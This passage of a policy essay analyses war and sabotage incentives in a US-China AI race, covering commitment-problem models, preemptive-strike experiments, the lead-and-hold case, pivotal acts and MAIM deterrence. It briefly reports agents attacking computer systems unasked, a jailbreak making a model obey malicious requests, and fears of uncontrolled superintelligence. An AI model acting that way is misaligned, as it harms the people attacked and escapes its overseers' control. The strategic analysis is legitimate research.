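In the best peace for the declining side, the rising side gives up the whole first prize. In the second period, the rising side offers only 0.1 of the second prize, which is what the declining side could get by fighting then. The declining side therefore attacks in the first period. The rising side can expect only 0.3 from that war, so both sides would gain if it could commit to handing over, say, 0.6 of the second prize. But when the second period comes, it will have no reason to hand over more than 0.1.

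If the declining side's chance falls only to 0.7, the second period is worth 0.6 to it, and peace is worth up to 1.6 in total. Peace is then better for it than war, but only if the rising side gives up at least nine tenths of the first prize.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the problem remains even if the declining side sets the terms. A rising side can credibly promise at most everything it has now, plus whatever remains later after it keeps what it could win by fighting. In the first example it could win 0.7 in the second period, which leaves 0.3. Even the most generous credible peace is therefore worth only 1.3, less than 1.5. In general, war follows when the rising side's prospects in a war improve from one period to the next by more than both sides together would save by not fighting.

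Powell finds that a shift in power also explains preemption. A country that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the rival.

### Applying the argument to AI

*Rationalist Explanations for War* argues that rational states fight mainly because they hide their strength and bluff about it, or because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to superintelligence and treats the lack of trust as the larger danger.

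The strength of the temptation to attack depends on how large the expected shift is, how fast it would happen, how long it would last and how likely an attack would be to work. The table shows the effect of each factor by varying the two-period example.

| What the declining side expects | Attack now | Best peace |
|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| There is a 25% risk of that fall, and otherwise no change | 1.5 | 1.55 |
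| Its chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Its chance falls from 0.8 to 0.7 for one period | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Its chance falls from 0.8 to 0.7 for three periods | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Its chance falls from 0.8 to 0.35 at once, for three periods | 3.1 | 1.95 |
| Its chance falls from 0.8 to 0.75, then 0.65, then 0.35 | 3.1 | 3.15 |

Any estimate of the size of the shift is a guess about technology that does not exist yet. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things that America's adversaries might doubt: whether AI could give any state a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use the advantage to threaten their survival. In the first row of the table, an attack makes sense only if the declining side thinks the fall is more than one third likely. A government that considered each of the three 70% likely, given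 the ones before, would put the chance of all three at 34%, just above that threshold. If it considered each 60% likely, the chance would be 22%, and it would wait.

That threshold would change if the stakes were higher. In the example, the loser misses out on a prize, but Patell and Guest think a government might risk nuclear war to escape a threat to its existence. Rivals would also have less reason to trust the leader's promises if its AI might pursue its own aims, because the leader could not guarantee what the AI would do.

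Speed matters because the rising side has to compensate the declining side out of what it holds before it becomes strong. In the last row, the declining side's chance falls to 0.35 in three steps, and at each step the rising side can offer just enough to prevent an attack. When the same fall happens all at once, the rising side has only one period's prize to offer, which is far too little. Patell and Guest say that a small American lead in AI might compound into a much larger one. That would be the dangerous pattern. A lead that grew over a decade would leave more time for compensation and for the other side to catch up.

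A small shift can also cause a war if it lasts. The fall to 0.7 is harmless when it lasts one period, but not when it lasts three, because the losses add up while the first prize stays the same size. A decisive strategic advantage lasts by definition, so it is the worst case. Patell and Guest argue that rivals would need less reassurance if they expected the advantage to be temporary. But a leader that knows its lead will end is also a declining power, so it has a reason to use the lead while it can.

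In the first row, war is worthwhile only if the declining side would win more than 60% of the time. Sabotage can be worthwhile at much lower odds. Suppose an attempt reduces the saboteur's payoff by 0.1, does not affect how the two sides divide the first prize, and keeps the rival from pulling ahead if it works. Success then makes the second period worth 0.7 to the saboteur instead of 0.1, so sabotage is worthwhile if it is more than 17% likely to work. If retaliation raised the loss from 0.1 to 0.3, sabotage would have to work at least half the time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. If they are right, preventing sabotage depends mostly on the fear of retaliation.

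### When both sides sabotage

In the two-period example, one side rises and the other declines, but in a close race both countries may fear decline. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but the simplest version of the game is a prisoner's dilemma whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

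Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repetition helps the two shopkeepers cooperate, but it may not help here, for the same reason it doesn't help Fearon's gunslingers.

In Root's models, misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others are dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries. They could restore cooperation by giving the two governments a reason to work together on nonproliferation. But as in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, a shared danger restrains a country only if holding back would reduce that danger. If China believed that an American project was about to produce an AI nobody could control, holding back would not protect China, and the danger would give it another reason for sabotage.

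### First strikes in the laboratory

Laboratory games can test whether fear alone makes people attack, though they can't show what governments would do. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) reports such a test, using a game also described in Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*. Two strangers each see a red button on a screen. If neither presses it before time runs out, both get the highest possible payoff. A player who presses it loses some of their payoff, makes the other player lose more, and disables the other's button. They play only once, so neither has a reason to attack for revenge or to build a reputation.

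Many participants pressed the button even though they had nothing to gain from it. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up with 176 participants, found that players attacked out of fear, not spite. The researchers also sorted players into arbitrary groups, and players attacked members of their own group as often as outsiders. The attacks suggest that Fearon is too confident that people who prefer peace will reach it, although these players were strangers who met once, while governments can talk for years.

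In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all past earnings and most future ones and could no longer strike. The study found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it in each other. Mutual trust considerably reduced the hostility. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), which added an arms race to the game, reports that as many as 80% of players struck in the original version.

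In their version, each player could buy one "rocket" per round for one Australian dollar. A strike destroyed the other player if the attacker had more rockets, both players if they had the same number, and only the attacker if the attacker had fewer. Striking cost money and earned nothing, so players who cared only about money would never have struck or bought a rocket.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
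|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One player starts ahead, but the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

Hiding the rockets made strikes rarer because attackers could not tell whom they would destroy, but it did not reduce spending on rockets. Secrecy about AI projects might discourage attacks in the same way, but Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests it would also make an agreement to slow down harder to sustain.

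An unequal start made strikes in the game much more common, and 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a rocket apart. Most of the pairs that stayed at peace had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A narrow lead may be more dangerous than a wide one because the leader still worries about the other player catching up. This doesn't apply directly to AI, where the usual worry is that the side that is behind will attack, because only the better-armed player in the game could strike without destroying itself.

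*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studied a game closer to the AI case and much like the two-period example. A rising player offered a share of 10 tokens in each of two stages, and a declining player could accept or fight for all 20. Fighting cost each player 5 tokens. The declining player's chance of winning fell from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second. Only the declining player could start a war, so it had no reason to fear an attack, only a worse bargain later.

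In the first version of the game, the declining player started with an 80% chance of winning. Fighting at once was worth 11 tokens on average to that player, while the rising player could credibly offer no more than 10. Theory therefore predicts war every time, but declining players fought in the first stage in 56.6% of games. The second version lowered the declining player's starting chance to 70%, which reduced the value of fighting to 9 tokens. The third kept the chance at 80% but required the rising player to keep its promises about the second stage. Theory predicts no wars in either of these versions, but declining players still fought early in 41.0% of games in the second and 44.3% in the third.

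The effects are in the direction Fearon and Powell predict, but much weaker than the theory implies. Many people accepted a peace slightly worse than war, and many others fought unnecessarily. The commitment problem was clear. When the games with non-binding promises and an 80% starting chance reached the second stage, rising players offered an average of about half a token out of 10. Promises about that stage did not affect whether declining players fought, and the declining players were right to ignore them.

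There were fewer wars when players could chat before each game, and also when they kept the same partner throughout. When Abbink and colleagues raised the cost of fighting from 5 tokens to 9, early wars almost disappeared, provided that the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage. When they cut it to 1 token, wars became more likely. Sabotaging a data center would do much less harm than a war between nuclear powers, unless the victim responded by starting one.

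## The case for getting there first and holding the lead

A government that fears falling behind can try to stay ahead instead of attacking its rival. People who favor this approach usually assume that somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever anyone else decides. So they want the more careful or more democratic side to build it first, with enough of a lead to stop and check its work.

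### Two years or two months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He points to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The war killed 292 people on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let its holder find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines.

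A larger lead also leaves more time for safety work. Aschenbrenner expects that the United States may have to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure it can control its systems. A country two years ahead could take those six months and still be 18 months ahead. A country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would probably skip the safety work.

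The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports Aschenbrenner on this point, since a longer lead makes the leader safer. But enmity matters just as much in the model, and Aschenbrenner could increase it by telling Americans that the free world's survival is at stake. If that message doubled the enmity, a leader would need twice the lead to be as safe as before.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly racing ahead for a few months. He would rather wait until the United States is clearly winning and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on who may have superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee of noninterference. But Fearon and Powell say a declining power cannot trust this kind of promise. China would also have had a reason to strike before the deal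 was offered, and Aschenbrenner accepts that the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous" at the start.

He says the United States limited the spread of nuclear weapons this way, but the history is less encouraging. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, after five countries had built nuclear weapons. The two superpowers negotiated it when each could already destroy the other.

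### Why a Chinese lead would be dangerous

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar case in several essays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking machines among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met standards such as rejecting AI-powered repression, and ideally every country would join.

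Fear of repression is a large part of the argument. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that dictators have always needed people to watch and punish others, and AI could remove that need. Aschenbrenner adds that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup, so the dictatorship could become permanent.

Both men also expect less caution from China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Anthropic offers some evidence for this. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The difference is large, but it concerns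 misuse, and developers may still be unable to control a model that refuses malicious requests.

Even a careful country might stop being careful in a close race. Amodei told ChinaTalk, an interview series, that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing ahead. Anthropic therefore wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese firms from copying American models. It also thinks China would be more willing to discuss safety if the United States were far ahead. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead to be "at least several months", which is closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years.

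*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter about Chinese AI, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, the first being that the next two years will decide the contest. Amodei published an earlier version of the two scenarios in January 2025, and Anthropic itself says the competition has no finish line. If so, a lead in 2028 might matter much less than the paper suggests.

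Bauschard's more basic objection is that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, but assumes when writing about China that the same systems will obey the Chinese government. A bomb doesn't raise this problem. If nobody can control the first superintelligence, it matters little which country built it. Amodei could answer that a lead gives the leader time to learn how to control AI, but then the lead only helps if the leader uses the time to do so.

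### What Washington has adopted

In a speech quoted in the essay *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, Trump said that America started the AI race and "is going to win it". Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

Amodei says he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but he wants to use part of the American lead for safety. Trump has refused to slow down, and Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the companies' worries as overblown or self-serving. The administration has therefore accepted the argument for having a lead, but not the argument for using part of it for safety. Its position has since softened slightly. In October, Bessent still complained of "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China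 were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

The case for a national race combines several claims that people rarely defend separately. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, lists them: AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, American dominance would be good, the United States can get there soon enough to make the effort worthwhile, and racing is still its best option after other countries react. The last claim depends on whether China would race anyway. In 2024 the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Critics objected that it gave no evidence that China was seeking AGI to dominate the United States, and Mateusz warns that such a program could itself start a race. China's plans have since become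 more ambitious, but it is hard to tell how much of that is a response to American policy.

### Getting through the uncertainty quickly

Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason in her chapter of the RAND volume. She argues that the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other in repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is even harder to observe than missiles because it is hidden in data and code. A faster race that both sides could watch would end the dangerous period sooner.

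Kreps also thinks that AGI could make crises safer. A government considering a blockade could use AGI to forecast how the other side would interpret the move and what might follow. If rival governments ran similar simulations, they might agree on what was likely to happen, even if they still wanted different things.

Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed. Governments would have to let others see test results and how much computing power each project uses, though they would not have to publish their models. Kreps admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress is worse off if its rival hides, and racing makes hiding more tempting. Aschenbrenner, who also wants to move fast, demands that American laboratories lock down their secrets at once. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Kreps, argues that the speed of the competition is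 itself the danger because it leads developers to cut corners on safety.

Speed also strengthens one of the motives for attack, because a declining country has more reason to fight over a sudden loss of power than a gradual one. A faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty and make the shift in power more sudden. That period may already be short. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Amodei thinks something like it could arrive within a year or two.

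### The same reasoning between companies

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, proposed the project that became the company. In 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk to object that the company structure under discussion could let him become a dictator. They told him that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one.

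According to Lawfare, Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the dangers seriously enough, and he helped found Anthropic. The company called its work a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

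Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted, but each also added a competitor. Whether this helps depends on how much more careful the newcomer is and how much the extra competition costs. Suppose a careless laboratory working alone would build a safe AI 60% of the time, and a careful one would do so 80% of the time. If the careful one enters the race and has an even chance of winning, it raises the chance of a safe outcome by 10 percentage points. But if the competition makes both laboratories hurry and lowers each one's chance of success by 15 points, the world is worse off than before. In general, entering helps only if

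w × g > d,

where w is the newcomer's chance of winning, g is how much safer its AI would be, and d is how much safety both lose by competing.

Amodei believes that a careful company can make its rivals safer, which would make d negative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the company in the lead. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

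The inequality also takes g as known, but each competitor has to estimate its own. A company that overrates its carefulness will enter a race it should have avoided or, if it is already racing, will hurry to keep the others from winning, as in Tan's account of the saviour premium. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why Amodei should be trusted to set the pace when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

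Countries flatter themselves in the same way. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* that American officials have called the United States the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) praises American companies for preventing alignment risks, but he also describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to. He says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American laboratories may still be more careful than Chinese ones, but that is a low standard if neither group can reliably control what it builds.

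### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, took the argument furthest. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that a careful project would have to do more than build a safe AI first. Chips improve and methods spread, so within a few years less careful groups could build an AI that kills everyone. Unless the first project acted to prevent this, it would only delay the disaster.

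The first project would therefore have to use its AI to stop all the others, which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act". His usual example is destroying every GPU, the type of chip most developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it to show how large the act would have to be. He also argues that no weak, obviously safe AI could perform a pivotal act, because any system that could stop every other project could also do enormous harm. Its developers would have to control an extremely powerful system on the first attempt. Yudkowsky does not think any existing laboratory could do this, and now campaigns for an international halt.

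Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had objected to the idea earlier that year in an essay on "pivotal act" intentions. He argued that a laboratory with such a plan does damage long before it can carry the plan out, because other developers will trust it less and will hurry to avoid being shut down by force. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, announcing such a plan would push enmity toward its maximum, which reduces the leader's safety as well as the followers'.

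Critch also denied that a single project has to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Even if the world must reach a point where nobody can build it, a laboratory could help by showing governments what its systems can do and letting them regulate everyone. Yudkowsky has little confidence that governments would act well or in time. But a project that acted alone would also have to surprise its rivals. Keeping the plan secret might not be enough, because rivals can work out for themselves what a decisive lead would allow.

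Aschenbrenner proposes a milder version of the same idea, with a state in place of a laboratory. He wants the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". Critch's objection applies to that plan too. Sputnik International, a Russian state outlet, reported in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) that even Amodei's much more modest call to restrict Chinese AI was criticized as "hostile" and "groundless".

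### Spending the lead

Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. A country that used a six-month lead for safety work would end up level with its rival, without the military advantage that was supposed to protect it.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, and that its research lead of a few months matters less. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If the two were equally capable, the American laboratory could keep up with the Chinese one in research using about 29% of its computing power, and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers, while keeping its advantage in chips.

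Some precautions would reduce a lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed safety laws would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. Carelessness can also cause delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might not be slower overall.

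These calculations show that the United States has room to be careful, but it may still choose not to be. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells the military to fear delay more than imperfect alignment, and a leading company can always use its spare computing power to extend its lead. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, but its competitors have no obligation to do the same.

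Holding the lead also depends on security. If China steals a finished model or copies the methods behind it, the United States could suddenly lose most of its research advantage. Parrack says the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state and would probably need government help. He would use part of the time gained by slowing down to improve their security.

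## The case for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any state trying to win the AI race outright should expect its rivals to sabotage its project before it finishes. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They called this threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they think governments can turn it into a stable system of deterrence. They want sabotage to remain possible, but defenses that keep a foreign government from stealing an AI model also make it harder for that government to sabotage one.

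### Why rivals would interfere

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in response to critics. If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond to them, perhaps including missile defenses good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. It could promise to use its AI only peacefully, but Russia, for example, would have no reason to believe such a promise from the United States. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described.

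They think the most likely route to such power is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, doubt that the United States or China could pull decisively ahead, because the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a few months' lead into an unbeatable one. It could also leave nobody in control, because people would supervise very little of the work. Fear of that outcome is another motive for sabotage, one that even America's allies would share and that was absent from the nuclear arms race.

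The methods escalate in steps, beginning with spying to find out what a rival is training and where. Hackers or blackmailed insiders might then tamper with the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If covert methods fail, open cyberattacks could disable a data center's cooling or the power plants that supply it. The next step is physical strikes on data centers, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think would probably be unnecessary, and the last is threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

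Hendrycks and Khoja think the lower rungs would work because AI projects are vulnerable. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A project that tried to protect itself against all of this would lose time to its competitors.

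### What already exists and what they propose

Besides recommending what governments should do, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that the superpowers already live under MAIM, since each can sabotage the other's projects and would have good reason to. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats this claim as a forecast that countries will use cyberattacks, or even strikes on computing and energy facilities, to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence.

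Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies spy on rival technology and prepare attacks on it even when little is at stake. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments have the foresight to go further, as does David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American security analysts already understand the stakes and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert.

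The ability to sabotage a project does not deter anyone without a threat to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they offer this as a reason to take the danger seriously. Those plans are also evidence that fear of sabotage is not yet holding the companies back. The claim that MAIM already exists is therefore only partly supported. The means exist, and perhaps the motives do too, but there is little sign of deterrence.

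Hendrycks and Khoja propose making the threat clearer and less likely to start a war. Governments would tell each other which activities would bring which response, and keep discussing the limits. They would build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also let others verify where their chips are and inspect their data centers, perhaps with the help of AI. The simplest version needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would lead to treaties, because a wary government is unlikely to accept a halt unless it can detect cheating and stop it.

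Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also ask governments not to harden AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. The 1972 limits on missile defenses were a similar bargain, but AI companies would find this one harder to accept. The request also conflicts with the tighter security that Aschenbrenner and Parrack want. A laboratory vulnerable to Chinese saboteurs might also be vulnerable to criminals, even though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

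### Sabotage instead of retaliation

Under MAD, a country responds after an attack with weapons that both sides already have, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival's weapon exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They call attacks under MAIM preemptive, though most would be preventive. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, but they say MAIM only has to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

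Wildeford and Delaney object that MAD relied on certain retaliation and on knowing who attacked, and that MAIM offers neither. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither. Their reply is largely right, because a rival whose AI projects are repeatedly sabotaged will eventually stop pursuing them, whether or not it knows who is responsible.

But a laboratory whose training run fails may suspect a bug rather than sabotage, and China might blame the United States for something Russia did. This is awkward for Hendrycks and Khoja, who also say that a state can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line when other communication has failed. The warning works only if the rival recognizes the sabotage and has some idea who did it.

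MAIM and MAD also differ in how willing a government would be to carry out its threat. Nuclear retaliation would be so terrible that strategists worried for decades about whether anyone would believe the threat. A cyberattack on a data center has few consequences for the attacker, so the threat is easier to believe and governments are much more likely to carry it out. A MAIM regime could therefore involve a steady exchange of small attacks, whereas MAD involved none.

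### Seeing how close a rival is

Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, argues that governments cannot observe each other's AI development well and that sudden jumps in capability could surprise them. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND add that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree the dangers are real but say they come from the race itself. They argue that governments that cannot see each other's progress may panic with or without MAIM, and that inspections would at least let them see more.

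An announced threat can make bad intelligence more dangerous, even though abandoning MAIM would not make anyone's intelligence better. A government that has promised to act against a recursion must decide, on the evidence it has, whether one has begun. If it wrongly waits, it may lose both the race and its credibility. It therefore has a reason to act on less evidence, like the nervous governments in Schelling's account of warning systems.

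The most important thing to monitor is whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments in a data center, which is also one of the hardest things to see from outside. Satellites can photograph the building and measure its heat, and inspectors can check where the chips are, but none of this shows who is choosing the experiments. Inspectors would need to look at the work itself, which is what a company most wants to keep secret. A government that expects an attack may also not want its rival to learn so much about its data centers.

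### Where the line should be

A threat also has to specify what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would not work, and they instead propose recursion, in which AIs design the next generation of AIs. They think disruption is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AIs is doing this with no human help.

Abecassis argues that this line would come too late, because a recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections. They add that if those projections are wrong, the same inspections could help governments enforce an earlier line with a wider margin of safety. This reply leaves much of Abecassis's point unanswered, since governments would have to draw the earlier line before they learned how fast a recursion goes.

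Companies may also approach a recursion gradually, which would make it harder to deter. Suppose AI does half of a laboratory's research this year, 80% next year and 95% the year after. Under a strict definition that requires full automation, the laboratory has not started a recursion, although its research may be moving almost as fast as if it had. A rival that tolerated 80% would struggle to explain to the world, or to its own generals, why 95% justified an attack.

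Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws, too, often require people to act "reasonably" without defining the word.

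These examples show that vague threats can work, but violations are easier to establish in both cases than in AI research. An attack on a power grid is a sudden event that everyone would notice. Courts decide what counts as reasonable, and both parties have to accept the verdict. No court can decide for the United States and China whether a research program has become autonomous. Regular talks, which Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, could narrow the disagreement if both governments were honest.

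### Delay and deterrence

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a more basic objection. They argue that a government loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well try to build advanced AI. Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would hurt a determined rival enough to deter it.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose finishing the project is worth V, the attempt costs k, sabotage works with probability q, and staying within the red line is worth S. Then it pays to cross the line if

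(1 − q)V − k > S.

With V = 10, k = 1 and S = 0, crossing is better than the alternative unless sabotage is at least 90% likely to work. The other rows change the cost of the attempt or the value of the alternative.

| What the developer faces | Success rate that sabotage needs in order to deter |
|---|---|
| An attempt costs 1, and holding back is worth nothing | 90% |
| Protecting the project raises the cost to 3 | 70% |
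| The cost is 1, but a safer kind of AI development is worth 4 | 50% |
| The cost is 3, and the safer kind is worth 4 | 30% |

The lower rows correspond to the reply from Hendrycks and Khoja. They would threaten sabotage only against especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so that a developer could continue with safer ones. They also expect a developer that presses ahead to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Their reply is strong for governments that can profit from ordinary AI, but weaker for a government that thinks its survival depends on superintelligence, because V is enormous for that government.

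The reply also leaves out how protection benefits the project. In this example, spending 2 more on protection is worthwhile if it lowers the saboteur's chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. A threat could then lead the project to protect itself better, which would make it harder to stop but no less dangerous.

A government may also have reason to attack even when its threat does not deter. In the earlier two-period example, sabotage was worth attempting if it was more than 17% likely to work. The stakes in that example are different, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But there is a wide range of probabilities at which sabotage is worth attempting yet too unlikely to work to deter a rival, so the rival keeps building and the government keeps attacking.

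Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be useful even if the rival kept rebuilding, because each attack would delay the project and the rival's persistence would show its intentions. Sabotage that only delays a project would still give governments some of the time MAIM was meant to provide. The value of that time would depend on how the two governments used it. They could negotiate inspections, or the victim could rebuild somewhere less exposed.

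### Whether threats lead to war

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics mistake self-defense for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. They expect opinion to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

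That answer depends on everyone agreeing about who is seeking dominance. American companies say their work benefits humanity, and Chinese leaders say they want a smart economy. Each government could honestly believe that its own recursion was a research program and its rival's a bid to rule the world. Each would then see its own sabotage as self-defense and its rival's as an act of war.

The more severe steps on the escalation ladder are harder to defend. If a rival hardens its project and ignores every warning, Hendrycks and Khoja say only that other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Against China or the United States, those steps might mean bombing a nuclear-armed country, a threat that is hard to believe. Milder threats are more believable but do less to stop a determined government.

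MAIM's proponents have a strong argument for leaving AI projects somewhat vulnerable, one that should appeal even to people who dislike the rest of MAIM. A state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If it can still hack those projects, it can try that before launching missiles.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War and want to deter conflict by making AI development more resilient. Nuclear strategists use "riding out" an attack to mean absorbing it and remaining able to respond. If sabotage achieves little, a rival has less reason to attempt it, and American progress can continue.

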